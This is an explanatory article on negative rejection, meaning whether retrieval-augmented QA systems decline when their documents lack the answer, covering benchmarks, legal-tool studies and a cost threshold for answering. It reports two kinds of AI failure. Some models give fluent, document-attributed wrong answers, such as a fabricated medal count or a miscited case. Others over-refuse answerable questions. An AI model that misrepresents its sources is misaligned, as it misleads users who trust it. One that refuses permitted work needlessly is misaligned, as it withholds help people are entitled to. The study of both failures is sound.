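# Negative rejection in question answering: measuring whether a system declines when its sources contain no answer

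## What negative rejection measures

Negative rejection is the ability of a question-answering system to decline a question when its documents do not contain the answer. Researchers test a system on questions that its documents cannot answer and report the share it declines. The term comes from research on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using documents retrieved by a search step. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) listed negative rejection among four abilities that a RAG system needs and introduced the test that gave the measure its name.

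### How a system ends up with documents that lack the answer

A language model working alone answers from its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can state from its training. That knowledge stops at some date and is limited on specialised subjects. RAG supplies text for the model to use when it answers. The system's operators first split their documents (a company's manuals, a body of law, a slice of the web) into passages and index them. When a question arrives, a search program called the retriever scores the passages against it by shared keywords, similarity of meaning, or both, and keeps the few best, commonly five. The system then gives the model those passages, the question and an instruction, and the model writes a reply.

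No step in that sequence ensures that the answer is among the five passages. The retriever ranks passages by their resemblance to the question and always returns the top five, however poor they are. A passage can closely resemble the question and still lack the answer. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born. The passage mentions the president and includes a birth date, but the date is that of his eldest son, Robert Todd Lincoln.

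Retrieved passages can lack the answer for two reasons. Sometimes the collection does not contain it. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft, and one of their questions is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The wiki did not describe that item until July 2025, and their collection stopped at the end of March 2025. The retriever returned pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor instead. At other times the collection contains the answer, but the retriever misses it. The collection could answer 700 of the test's questions, and the five retrieved passages included the one with the target fact for 91.0% of them. For the other 63, the model did not receive that passage, though another passage may occasionally have contained the same fact.

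Better search makes such misses rarer but makes the remaining ones harder to spot. Amiraz and colleagues gave a model one irrelevant passage at a time and told it to output a fixed no-response marker if the passage lacked the answer. They defined the passage's "distracting effect" as the probability that the model would output anything else. Irrelevant passages that the retriever ranked high had a larger effect than those it ranked low. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the candidates, further raised the average effect in the top positions. Their explanation is that an irrelevant passage reaches the top only when the search wrongly scores it as relevant, and whatever caused that error is likely to mislead the model too.

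### The rate and its denominator

The measure itself is one division:

*negative rejection rate = unanswerable questions on which the system declines ÷ all unanswerable questions in the test*

If a test has 300 unanswerable questions and the system declines 135 of them, it has declined 45%. Chen and colleagues call this the "rejection rate", and *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) uses "negative rejection rate" for the same kind of count. Thakur and colleagues use "Correct Abstention Rate", with stricter rules about which replies qualify. Here, "decline", "refusal" and "abstention" all mean saying that one lacks the information to answer.

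The negative rejection score covers only questions that the documents don't answer, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100%. Refusals of answerable questions, called false refusals, therefore need a separate count.

The main difficulty is defining "unanswerable", because researchers disagree on which sources count. Chen and colleagues say a system should decline when none of the retrieved documents contains the required knowledge. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, ran the same benchmark with a narrower definition. They say the system should decline when the documents do not help and the model's own knowledge is also insufficient. Thakur and colleagues also count both the documents and the model's knowledge.

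Readers can interpret a negative rejection rate only if they know whether the test counts the model's parametric knowledge as a source or only the documents. Suppose someone asks which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, the documents all concern other years, and the model remembers from training that it was Norway. Answering "Norway" is a failure if only the documents count, because the model should have declined, but it is correct if parametric knowledge also counts, because the question was then answerable.

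### Refusals and failures of other kinds

Systems also refuse requests because they are harmful, and the wording can be much the same. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) sort the grounds for refusing into three: the query, the limits of the model's knowledge, and human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) give an example of each in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. A question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out is ambiguous unless it gives a year. No model can know who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, because the novel doesn't exist. A model may be able to write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, but it should refuse anyway. Negative rejection concerns the first two grounds, not refusals based on human values. Wen and colleagues class insufficient context under the query, and the limits of the model's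 knowledge also matter when a test counts what the model remembers.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a model with a good record of refusing dangerous requests will also be good at admitting ignorance. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four prompts on a shared topic and in a shared format: one to refuse for lack of knowledge, one to refuse on safety grounds, and a harmless, answerable twin for each. They compared the internal activations of six models across these prompts. Moving from the answerable twin to the prompt to be refused shifted the activations in similar directions for both types of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement (1 would mean identical directions).

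The models share some internal mechanisms between safety refusals and knowledge refusals, but the transfer is uneven. A classifier that Son and colleagues trained to distinguish safety refusals from their matched counterparts also sorted the knowledge prompts with 80 to 86% accuracy. One trained on the knowledge prompts reached only 58 to 63% on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The knowledge prompts asked about fictional or unsupported things and came without documents, so the result applies to RAG only by analogy. Still, it shows that testing one kind of refusal can't substitute for testing the other.

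Negative rejection covers missing information, which is one of several good reasons to decline a question about documents. *RefusalBench* (2025) has separate codes for a false premise in the question, an ambiguous question, documents that contradict each other, a mismatch in the level of detail, and a question that does not ask for a fact. Its code for missing information is used only when none of the others applies.

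An answer is faithful if the retrieved documents support what it says, whether or not it is true. The answer "Norway" above, which the system gave from memory, is true but unfaithful. A refusal makes no claim about medals for the documents to support, so a faithfulness score has little to measure. Even if a system is faithful every time it answers, we still don't know how often it declines when it should.

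The remaining related ability is ignoring noise, which Chen and colleagues call noise robustness. Noise documents are related to the question but don't contain its answer, like the passage about Lincoln's son. If the retriever returns four noise documents and one that contains the answer, the model has to find the answer in that one and ignore the rest. Negative rejection applies when all the retrieved documents are noise.

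### The Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark

Tests of abstention existed before RAG. SQuAD 2.0, from 2018, checked whether a program would abstain when a passage lacked the answer. Chen and colleagues brought such tests to a setting with a search engine and a chatbot. Their Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB) has four parts, one for each ability they thought a RAG system needs: noise robustness, negative rejection, information integration (combining facts from several documents) and counterfactual robustness (noticing that a document is wrong).

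They began with recent news articles, so that the models would be unlikely to know the answers from training. ChatGPT read each article and produced an event, a question and an answer, for instance who received the 2022 Nobel Prize for Physiology and Medicine, with "Svante Pääbo" as the answer and "Svante Paabo" as an accepted spelling. The researchers checked the answers by hand and dropped questions for which a search engine would struggle to find anything. For every remaining question they fetched ten web pages through Google, cut the text into chunks of at most 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and kept the 30 chunks that best matched the question, along with Google's own snippets. Then they sorted all this material into two piles. Positive documents contained the answer and negative documents did not. (The "negative" in negative rejection presumably comes from here.)

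In the negative rejection test, the model received five negative documents per question, meaning documents that did not contain the answer. There were 600 base questions, 300 in English and 300 in Chinese. The negative documents came from a real search for the question, so they were on related topics. For example, a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature would come with reports on the prizes of other years.

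Within each language, the model received the same instruction for all four parts of the benchmark. It was warned that the documents might contain noise or factual errors, and told to answer accurately if the answer was there. If it was not, the model was to reply with a fixed sentence: "I can not answer the question because of the insufficient information in documents." It was given another fixed sentence for documents with factual errors. A model that failed this test had therefore been told that it could decline and how to phrase it.

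Chen and colleagues scored the replies in two ways. The strict score counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained the fixed sentence. Because models do not always follow instructions exactly, Chen and colleagues also had ChatGPT judge whether each reply conveyed in any form that the documents lacked the information.

Fresh news becomes a less reliable test once models have trained on it. A model trained after 2023 has quite possibly read who won the 2022 prizes, and if it names the winners, a rule that counts only the documents will mark it wrong. The benchmark also had errors in its data. In March 2024 its makers released refined files, removing incorrect positive and negative documents and correcting some of the answers. The original scores predate these corrections.

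### What the first models scored

The table gives the rejection rates, in percent, of the six models that Chen and colleagues tested, under both ways of scoring. The last column is from the noise robustness test and shows how often each model answered correctly in English when four of its five documents were noise. Newer models and harder tests have since superseded these scores.

| Model | English, fixed sentence | English, judged by ChatGPT | Chinese, fixed sentence | Chinese, judged by ChatGPT | English accuracy, four noise documents of five |
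|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 24.67 | 45.00 | 5.33 | 43.33 | 76.00 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 9.00 | 25.00 | 6.33 | 17.00 | 70.67 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 10.33 | 41.33 | 6.33 | 36.33 | 57.33 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 17.00 | 33.33 | 3.37 | 24.67 | 60.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 31.00 | 35.67 | 8.67 | 25.33 | 73.67 |
| BELLE-7B-2M | 5.67 | 32.33 | 5.33 | 13.67 | 64.67 |

(Vicuna's 3.37 is probably a misprint, since with 300 questions the nearest possible value is 3.33.)

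No model declined even half the time, on either the lenient or the strict score. ChatGPT had the highest judged rates, but it still declined only 45.00% of the time in English and 43.33% in Chinese, despite an explicit instruction to say when the information was missing.

The two scoring methods also give very different results for the same replies. In English, ChatGPT produced the fixed sentence for 74 of 300 questions, while the judge found a refusal in 135, so at least 61 replies declined in other words. In Chinese the counts are 16 and 130. By the strict score, which requires the fixed sentence, ChatGPT declined nearly five times as often in English as in Chinese, but by the judge's more lenient score the rates differ by less than two percentage points. Most of the apparent language gap is therefore a difference in how often ChatGPT reproduced the fixed sentence. The ranking of models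 also changes with the method. In English, Qwen-7B-Chat leads on the fixed sentence and ChatGPT leads on the judge's score. Chen and colleagues concluded from this that other software cannot rely on a set phrase to detect when a model has refused.

ChatGLM2-6B, one of the smaller models, was asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics. The reference answer is Norway, but none of the five documents contained it, so the correct output was the fixed refusal sentence. The model instead replied that the country was Germany, with a total of 31 medals, including 14 gold, 14 bronze and 31 silver. Those figures add up to 59. According to Chen and colleagues, the information was about the 2018 Games, and they class the error as concept confusion. The reply opens with "Based on the information provided in the document", so a reader who did not check it would have had little warning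 that it was wrong.

The second question, about who will direct the film *Irredeemable*, is less clear-cut. The reference answer is Jeymes Samuel. The model replied that, according to its document, Fox had attached the writer-director Adam McKay to the adaptation, and concluded that the answer was McKay. Chen and colleagues treat this as a case of evidence uncertainty, since the document mentions a contact with McKay without stating that he is the director. But if the reply paraphrases its document fairly, many human readers would have drawn the same conclusion. A document counts as negative if it lacks the reference answer, even if it points to a different one, so a model can follow its document fairly closely and still fail the test.

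Chen and colleagues took such errors to mean that retrieval makes declining harder, because related documents mislead models. But they reported no run of this test without documents. Thakur and colleagues compared models with and without retrieval and found the opposite for nearly all the models they tried.

The last column of the table is the reason for treating negative rejection as a separate ability. With four noise documents and one that contained the answer, ChatGPT answered 76.00% of the English questions correctly, down from 96.33% with no noise. The rejection test uses the same base questions but replaces the one good document with a fifth noise document. ChatGPT declined to answer in 45% of those cases at best, so a model that can usually pick out the relevant document may still fail to decline when there is none.

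The point is clearer in the other models. ChatGLM2-6B had the lowest accuracy of the six under heavy noise but the second-highest judged rejection rate in English. Its predecessor, ChatGLM-6B, was third in accuracy and had the lowest rejection rate. Six models is a small sample, and part of this pattern may reflect how readily each model answered at all, since a model that declines often will also miss some questions it could have got right. Still, a model could plausibly be good at finding answers amid noise and bad at declining. If it always takes the closest match in its documents, it will do well when the answer is there and give a wrong one, such as Germany's 31 medals, when it isn't.

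## Why declining can be the safer response

ChatGLM2-6B wrongly named Germany as the country with the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, and its reply included a country, a medal count and a reference to the document, just as a correct answer would have. A language model writes unsupported answers as fluently as supported ones, so a reader can tell them apart only by opening the sources. People choose a source-based system largely to avoid doing that, and because they trust its use of documents, they are likely to check it less than they would a chatbot without sources. Any error they miss then carries over into whatever they use the answer for. If the system declines instead, the user knows they still need an answer and can look elsewhere.

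A citation to a real source does little to protect the reader from a wrong answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) report an exchange in which Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, was asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had seen the same problem in practice, and said the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis produce text that "sounds reasonable" but often cite cases that do not support the principle claimed.

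Such errors do reach courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (false or invented statements by a model), 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of these matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. In one such case, which a US federal court dealt with in October 2026, the person who wrote the filings had relied on Westlaw's AI for legal propositions and conceded not having checked them. The database does not give a total number of filings for comparison, so it cannot show how often such errors occur.

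### Rulings, treatment and software agents

Islamic law has a long tradition of declining to answer. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) quotes a jurists' proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge. The right answer can also depend on which of the four main Sunni schools of law a person follows. For example, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe a funeral prayer for a person whose body is absent, but the Maliki and Hanafi schools do not. A system that retrieves only a Shafi'i text could therefore give a Maliki questioner a fluent, well-sourced answer that is wrong for that person. The questioner could then act on it in worship and might never notice the error.

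Atif and colleagues tested models without documents, so their results concern what the models learned in training. They told GPT-4o to say "I don't know" at the slightest suspicion that it might not know. It never said so on any of the 48 English questions about rulings, and it got about 45% of them wrong.

The same argument applies in medicine, where the harm falls on a patient. If a clinician asks for the maximum dose for a child and the retrieved guideline covers only adults, presenting the adult dose as the answer is worse than giving no answer. The evidence is more limited here, though. Demir cites a 2026 comparison by Du and colleagues in which most models struggled to recognise that the correct answer to a medical question was missing. The comparison tested models, so it doesn't show how often tools in clinical use make this mistake.

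A software agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps, may use an answer that no person reads. Thakur and colleagues argue that unsupported answers matter most in this setting. When they asked the model Qwen3 32B about copper horse armor, its answer was that the game had no such item and that the armor would therefore provide 0 armor points. A player holding the armor would see at once that this is wrong, but an agent choosing that player's equipment might discard the armor. The argument is plausible but untested, because Thakur and colleagues did not run agents on these answers.

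### When an answer is worth the risk

None of this means that a system should decline whenever it has some doubt. How much doubt is too much depends on what a mistake costs, and a little algebra makes the dependence exact. Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A system that answers gains 1 with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*:

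*expected score of answering = p − c(1 − p)*

Answering beats declining when this is above 0, which means *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, or

*p > c ÷ (1 + c)*

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good (*c* = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. At *c* = 9 it needs a probability above 0.9, and at *c* = 99 above 0.99. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers (*c* = 0), so under their grading the system should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule but starts with the confidence *t* that a model should have before it answers, then sets the penalty for a mistake at *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 9 when *t* = 0.9.

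The documents affect the decision by changing *p*. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when its passages contain the answer and 30% of the time when they are all noise. At *c* = 9, answering earns an average of 0.5 points per question when the passages contain the answer and loses 6 when they don't. The rule also lets the model answer without any document if its memory is reliable enough, as with Norway's medals. A lawyer who needs an authority to cite should therefore define *p* as the probability that the answer is both correct and supported.

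The rule also depends on the system estimating *p* well. A system that estimates *p* at 0.95 when it is right 70% of the time will keep answering at *c* = 9 and lose 2 points per question on average.

### Who sets the loss

Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They suggest stating a threshold in the instructions for each question, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. Someone who deploys a system for one purpose can choose a less arbitrary threshold. Demir thinks the lawyer or firm using a legal tool should make this choice, not the vendor, because it is a decision about acceptable risk. This seems right, since the vendor doesn't know the details of the legal matter and doesn't have to appear before the judge.

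The size of *c* depends on whether someone checks the answer before acting on it. A lawyer who reads every cited case before filing will catch most wrong answers and lose only time, so *c* is small. But this much checking also reduces the work the tool saves, and Magesh and colleagues describe lawyers as caught between verifying everything by hand and using the tool without knowing its risks. Many people who represent themselves in court can't check a citation at all, so their *c* is higher. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that lay wording and popular legal misconceptions plausibly make hallucination more frequent. If so, these users also have a lower *p*. For any given task, *c* is highest when an agent acts without review, because no one can catch an error before it does harm.

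Nobody seems to have measured *c*. For legal research, Demir is aware of no study that weighs the harm of a wrong citation against the cost of a needless review, and his values (1, 5 and 10) are illustrations, like the 9 above.

### Wrong answers and refusals in legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial products between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before running them, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or claimed support from a source that did not provide it. "Incomplete" combines refusals with correct answers that lacked citations, so it is not a refusal rate. The last three columns show the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to, and one answer can have several causes.

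| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Poor retrieval (%) | Inapplicable authority (%) | Reasoning error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 47 | 38 | 28 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 20 | 23 | 61 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 34 | 34 | 49 |

Declining would prevent only some of these errors. When someone asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source about moral turpitude, a different concept. It should have reported that it lacked the right source. Westlaw's tool had the relevant passage for a question about *Bragg v. Linden Research* but presented the defendant's announcement as the court's own position. A better rule for declining would not obviously have helped there, because the tool had the evidence but misinterpreted it.

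Multiplying the columns suggests that poor retrieval contributed to a hallucination on about 8% of all questions put to Lexis+ AI and about 7% of those put to Westlaw, while reasoning errors contributed on about 5% and 20%. Westlaw's hallucination rate was much higher almost entirely because of reasoning errors. These figures are approximate because Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages the model had received.

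A tool that gives incomplete responses to most questions can still be unreliable when it does answer. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, which helps explain why it left 62% of the questions incomplete. It still produced nearly as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the figures with caution because the products have changed since then. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates do not represent everyday research.

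More recent figures come from systems that researchers built themselves. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested combinations of two retrievers and four language models on questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the text, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The paper also reports rates for contradicted claims alone, but these are not safe to use because some are higher than the rates that should include them (16.6% against 8.3% for one system).

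Demir's own experiment separates the two kinds of error more cleanly, although it involves no retrieval. Each item is an excerpt from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, with the earlier case's holding (what it decided) removed. The model chooses among five candidate holdings and a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the six text-generating models, picked a wrong holding in 37.8% of those items, but his figures imply that it did so in only about 10% of the items that listed the correct holding. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates are 85.6% and about 31%.

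### The case against declining

A false refusal withholds help that the system could have given. In Demir's test, Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, had the lowest rate of wrong picks, 30.1%. But it also declined 26.2% of the items whose correct holding was on the list, while no text-generating model declined more than 8% of them. The trade-off was more extreme in FiqhQA, Atif and colleagues' test on Islamic rulings, where telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to be careful removed nearly all its errors along with most of its useful answers. With the warning, it declined 90% of the Arabic questions, answered about 9% correctly and got about 1% wrong. Without the warning, on the full set of Arabic questions, it was fully correct on 26% and partly correct on another 51%.

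People who get a refusal still need an answer, and they may turn to a less reliable source. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 working without documents hallucinated on 43% of the legal questions in the study by Magesh and colleagues. A lawyer who gives up on Lexis+ AI and uses such a chatbot instead could be exchanging a 17% risk of hallucination for a 43% one. Users also learn to ignore refusals after seeing needless ones. Someone who has learned that rewording a question usually produces an answer will also reword it after a justified refusal, and so miss the warning. None of these tests measured that effect, but it very likely exists.

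The threshold rule can take in these objections. It already counts the withheld help, because a system that declines gives up the 1 point for a correct answer. The other harms need a cost of their own. If each refusal costs *d* points, answering is better when *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > −*d*, which gives

*p > (c − d) ÷ (1 + c)*

With *c* = 9, a refusal penalty of *d* = 1 lowers the threshold for answering from 0.9 to 0.8, and a penalty of 4 lowers it to 0.5. Once a refusal does as much harm as a wrong answer, the system should always answer. Even a small penalty can add up. At *d* = 0.1, Gemini's 90 refusals per 100 Arabic questions would cancel the value of its 9 correct answers. For some questions, asking for the missing information is better than either answering or refusing. Atif and colleagues say this of rulings on financial and social transactions, where a competent adviser would ask about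 the circumstances.

Demir tried accepting Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when a second, cheaper model chose the same option, and otherwise sending the item to a person. Per 100 items, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0 to 12.7. The check is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and most lawyers would surely consider it worse than that.

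If a wrong citation counts as much as ten reviews, however, the checked system's errors and reviews are together equivalent to about 107 reviews per 100 items. Sending every item to a person would count as only about 69, the number of items that had a correct holding to find. Demir found that at this weight the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to review. When errors count that heavily, a firm that follows the rule has a tool that leaves most of the work to its lawyers, and it may reasonably ask whether the tool is worth having.

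## How questions without an answer are made

A negative rejection rate depends on which questions someone has labeled as having no answer in the sources. Researchers define "no answer" and build these questions in different ways, and either choice can raise or lower a system's score.

### Which knowledge counts

The main dispute is whether knowledge the model remembers from training can make a question answerable. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, consider only the documents, as Chen and colleagues do, and call a question answerable if the retrieved documents support at least one claim in its reference answer.

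Their reason is that memory distorts the scores. Suppose a reference answer makes four claims and the documents support two of them. A model that keeps to its documents can state at most two, while one that fills in the rest from memory can state all four. If *G* is the set of claims in the reference answer and *D* the set of claims that the documents support, the model that keeps to its documents has a ceiling on its recall, the share of reference claims it states:

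*highest possible recall = |G ∩ D| ÷ |G|*

A model that goes beyond its documents is not limited by what they contain, so it can score higher than one that keeps to them. Song and colleagues therefore score only the claims that the documents support. They concede in a footnote that many applications also expect a model to use its own knowledge.

Thakur and colleagues call a question unanswerable only if the answer is in neither the documents nor the model's memory. When they gave models the documents-only instructions from another benchmark, the models declined many answerable questions. But Thakur and colleagues' definition is harder to apply, because researchers must also show that the model never learned the fact. The next model may have learned it, so the label may not hold for every model, as a documents-only label does.

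As in the example of Norway's medals, the same reply can pass under one rule and fail under the other. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, used a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you". The answer is Tami Lynn, but Setiawan changed the name in the passage to Anne Archer and put the passage among four others that lacked the answer. If a model replies "Tami Lynn" from memory, a test that accepts parametric knowledge would count the reply as correct. Setiawan counts it as a failure because the test measures whether the model detects that its context is unreliable. Three small models, told to abstain when the context was insufficient, still answered 41.6% of the questions that came with an altered passage. Only 3% of those answers were correct, and 63% repeated the planted name.

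Researchers also differ on whether "the documents" means the few passages the model received or the whole collection. This choice changes whether a question is labeled answerable whenever the retriever misses the passage with the answer.

### Near-misses and noise

One way to get unanswerable questions is to pay people to write them. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had crowdworkers write more than 50,000 questions that a given paragraph seemed to answer but did not. If a paragraph names the architect of a museum, for instance, a worker might ask who designed its gardens. The researchers added these questions to the Stanford Question Answering Dataset to make SQuAD 2.0. A strong system of the time scored 86% on the original dataset and 66% on the new one, using a measure of word overlap called F1.

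The workers wrote each question against a single paragraph, so a question labeled unanswerable might have an answer on the next page, where a search system could find it. The workers also invented the questions to defeat a program, so the questions may differ from what users ask.

The alternative is to keep an answerable question and remove the documents that answer it, as Chen and colleagues did with their five negative documents. Setiawan did this for 1,000 questions from two public datasets. Each question came with the five highest-ranked passages that were not marked as relevant and contained no accepted form of the answer. The same questions also appeared with their proper passages, so the models could not tell from the wording which ones to decline. With an explicit instruction to abstain, the models answered at most 3% of the questions that came only with passages without the answer.

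The method's weak point is that it searches for the answer's exact words, so it can miss passages that imply the answer. For example, a passage saying that a singer was 30 in 1972 implies that she was born around 1942, but doesn't contain "1942". The method also reuses questions that may have been in models' training data.

### Out-of-scope questions and UAEval4RAG

Out-of-scope questions are the easiest kind to produce, because nobody needs to read the collection to know that they are out of scope. A question about Japan's flag, for example, is out of scope for FARSIQA, which answers questions about Islam. But such questions are also easy to decline. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, point out that a system often rejects generic questions because its search found nothing relevant, without recognising anything wrong with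 the request. A Disney chatbot asked how to commit a financial crime will probably refuse because its documents are about Disney. A high rejection rate on such questions may not show how well a system declines questions that are on the right subject but have no answer in the collection.

Peng and colleagues therefore built UAEval4RAG, a framework that generates unanswerable requests for whatever collection its user supplies. It covers six categories. Five of them start from a random passage, from which a language model writes a request and an explanation of why the request fits the category. A second prompt then checks both. The five are:

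- underspecified requests ("Is a pet allowed?", with no place named)
- false presuppositions (the opening date of a Disney resort in Georgia, where there is none)
- nonsense ("How do I turn purple into time?")
- requests for a format that the system lacks, such as a photo from a text-only system
- unsafe requests, such as how to disable the seat-belt chime in other people's cars

The sixth category, out-of-database requests, is the closest to negative rejection. The program extracts key phrases from the collection, fetches recent news on them, and has a model write a question and answer from each article. It then retrieves the six passages in the collection closest to the question and has a model answer from those. If this answer does not match the one from the news, the program labels the question out-of-database. "I don't know" also counts as no match, so if the model overlooks an answer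 in those passages, the program wrongly labels the question unanswerable.

Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two collections and found that 92% fitted their category. They checked each request against the category's definition, which is less demanding than searching the collection for an answer.

The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses from three models on 600 requests per collection, apparently 100 in each category. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and MuSiQue contains questions that require combining several facts. An acceptable response to an out-of-database request is a refusal or a statement that the data are insufficient.

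| Collection and model | All six | Out-of-database | False presupposition | Nonsense | Unsafe | Wrong format | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, GPT-4o | 52.5 | 81 | 81 | 46 | 58 | 32 | 17 |
| TriviaQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.0 | 95 | 94 | 79 | 76 | 88 | 30 |
| TriviaQA, Gemini Pro | 51.0 | 77 | 74 | 51 | 54 | 16 | 34 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-4o | 59.8 | 85 | 77 | 58 | 52 | 42 | 45 |
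| MuSiQue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8 | 97 | 93 | 83 | 94 | 90 | 70 |
| MuSiQue, Gemini Pro | 61.0 | 79 | 73 | 68 | 56 | 40 | 50 |

Out-of-database requests were the easiest for every model. GPT-4o responded acceptably to 81% of the questions whose answers were merely missing, so its overall figure of 52.5% on TriviaQA badly understates its negative rejection rate. The overall figure also includes unsafe requests, which test a different behaviour.

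### Facts later than the corpus

News-based questions are one example of a broader method, in which researchers ask about facts newer than the collection. Thakur and colleagues did this with wiki pages created after their cut-off date. The collection probably lacks the answers to such questions, but the date doesn't prove it, because a new page can restate an old fact. Some answers can also be guessed. For example, if iron tools in Minecraft accept an enchantment, the new copper tools may well accept it too. Thakur and colleagues kept such questions and still require a refusal, because neither the wiki nor the model's training establishes the answer.

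The larger difficulty is that models keep learning newer facts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, used UAEval4RAG to generate out-of-database questions for two large collections. Systems without access to the news articles should have been unable to answer, but they answered 26% of the questions correctly with GPT-4o, 33% with GPT-5 and 39% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Liu and colleagues attribute this to parametric knowledge, which is probably right, though some answers may have been in passages outside the six that were checked. They report no run without documents, which would distinguish between these explanations.

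The paper's own method produces harder questions. A model receives two to six passages, including at least one from recent outside articles, and writes a question that requires several of them. When the other passages come from the collection, the system being tested can find most of the information it needs but still lack one key fact. The share of questions that systems answered correctly fell to between 12% and 19%. With GPT-4o, the share of acceptable responses fell from 67% to 24%, but with GPT-5 it was 28% on both sets of questions.

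### Controlled changes to a question and its passage

For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues started from questions that models could already answer and introduced known defects. They wrote 176 instructions, which they call levers, each for one kind of change. A lever might remove a chief executive's name from a passage when the question asks for it, or add a contradiction so that the passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. The levers cover six categories of defect at three intensities. A competent model should still answer after a low-intensity change and decline after a medium or high one. The low-intensity items are meant to catch models that refuse over minor defects.

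Four models applied the levers, and each then checked every altered item, including its own. Only items that all four approved were kept. This strictness seems justified because, on the set with one document per question, the models approved an average of 91.0% of their own items but 82.1% of each other's, and some pairs agreed little more often than they would have by chance.

The researchers made one set of 1,600 items from 100 questions that each came with a single Wikipedia passage. They made a second set of 1,506 items from 100 questions that each came with ten passages, some relevant and some noise. All the leading models had answered the original single-passage questions correctly, so a failure on an altered version is more likely to come from the alteration. An expert reviewed 180 items from each set and passed 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the ten-passage items.

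Of more than 30 models, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on the single-passage set (73.0%), and DeepSeek-R1 had the best on the ten-passage set (47.4%), where Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%. There are too few flawed items to explain such low results. However, the figures are not negative rejection rates, because Muhamed and colleagues also required the model to give the right reason for refusing. A model got no credit if it declined because information was missing when the intended defect was an ambiguity.

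On the single-passage set, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the items it should have declined, a rejection rate of about 96%, but its reason for declining matched the intended one only 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the answerable items. Those items were all designed to have a small defect, so this figure probably overstates how often it would refuse questions without one.

Muhamed and colleagues also argue for generating new items for every evaluation, because models can train on published ones. If such training moves the score on old items 10 percentage points away from a model's true ability, adding more old items will not remove that gap. With fresh items, the only error comes from sampling, and it shrinks as the number of items grows. This holds only if the fresh items are labeled correctly, and training can still distort scores for anyone who reuses the two published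 sets.

Deliberately damaged sources may not resemble those in real collections, which are incomplete or contradict each other less openly. The method also does not test retrieval, because the model receives passages that someone has already chosen.

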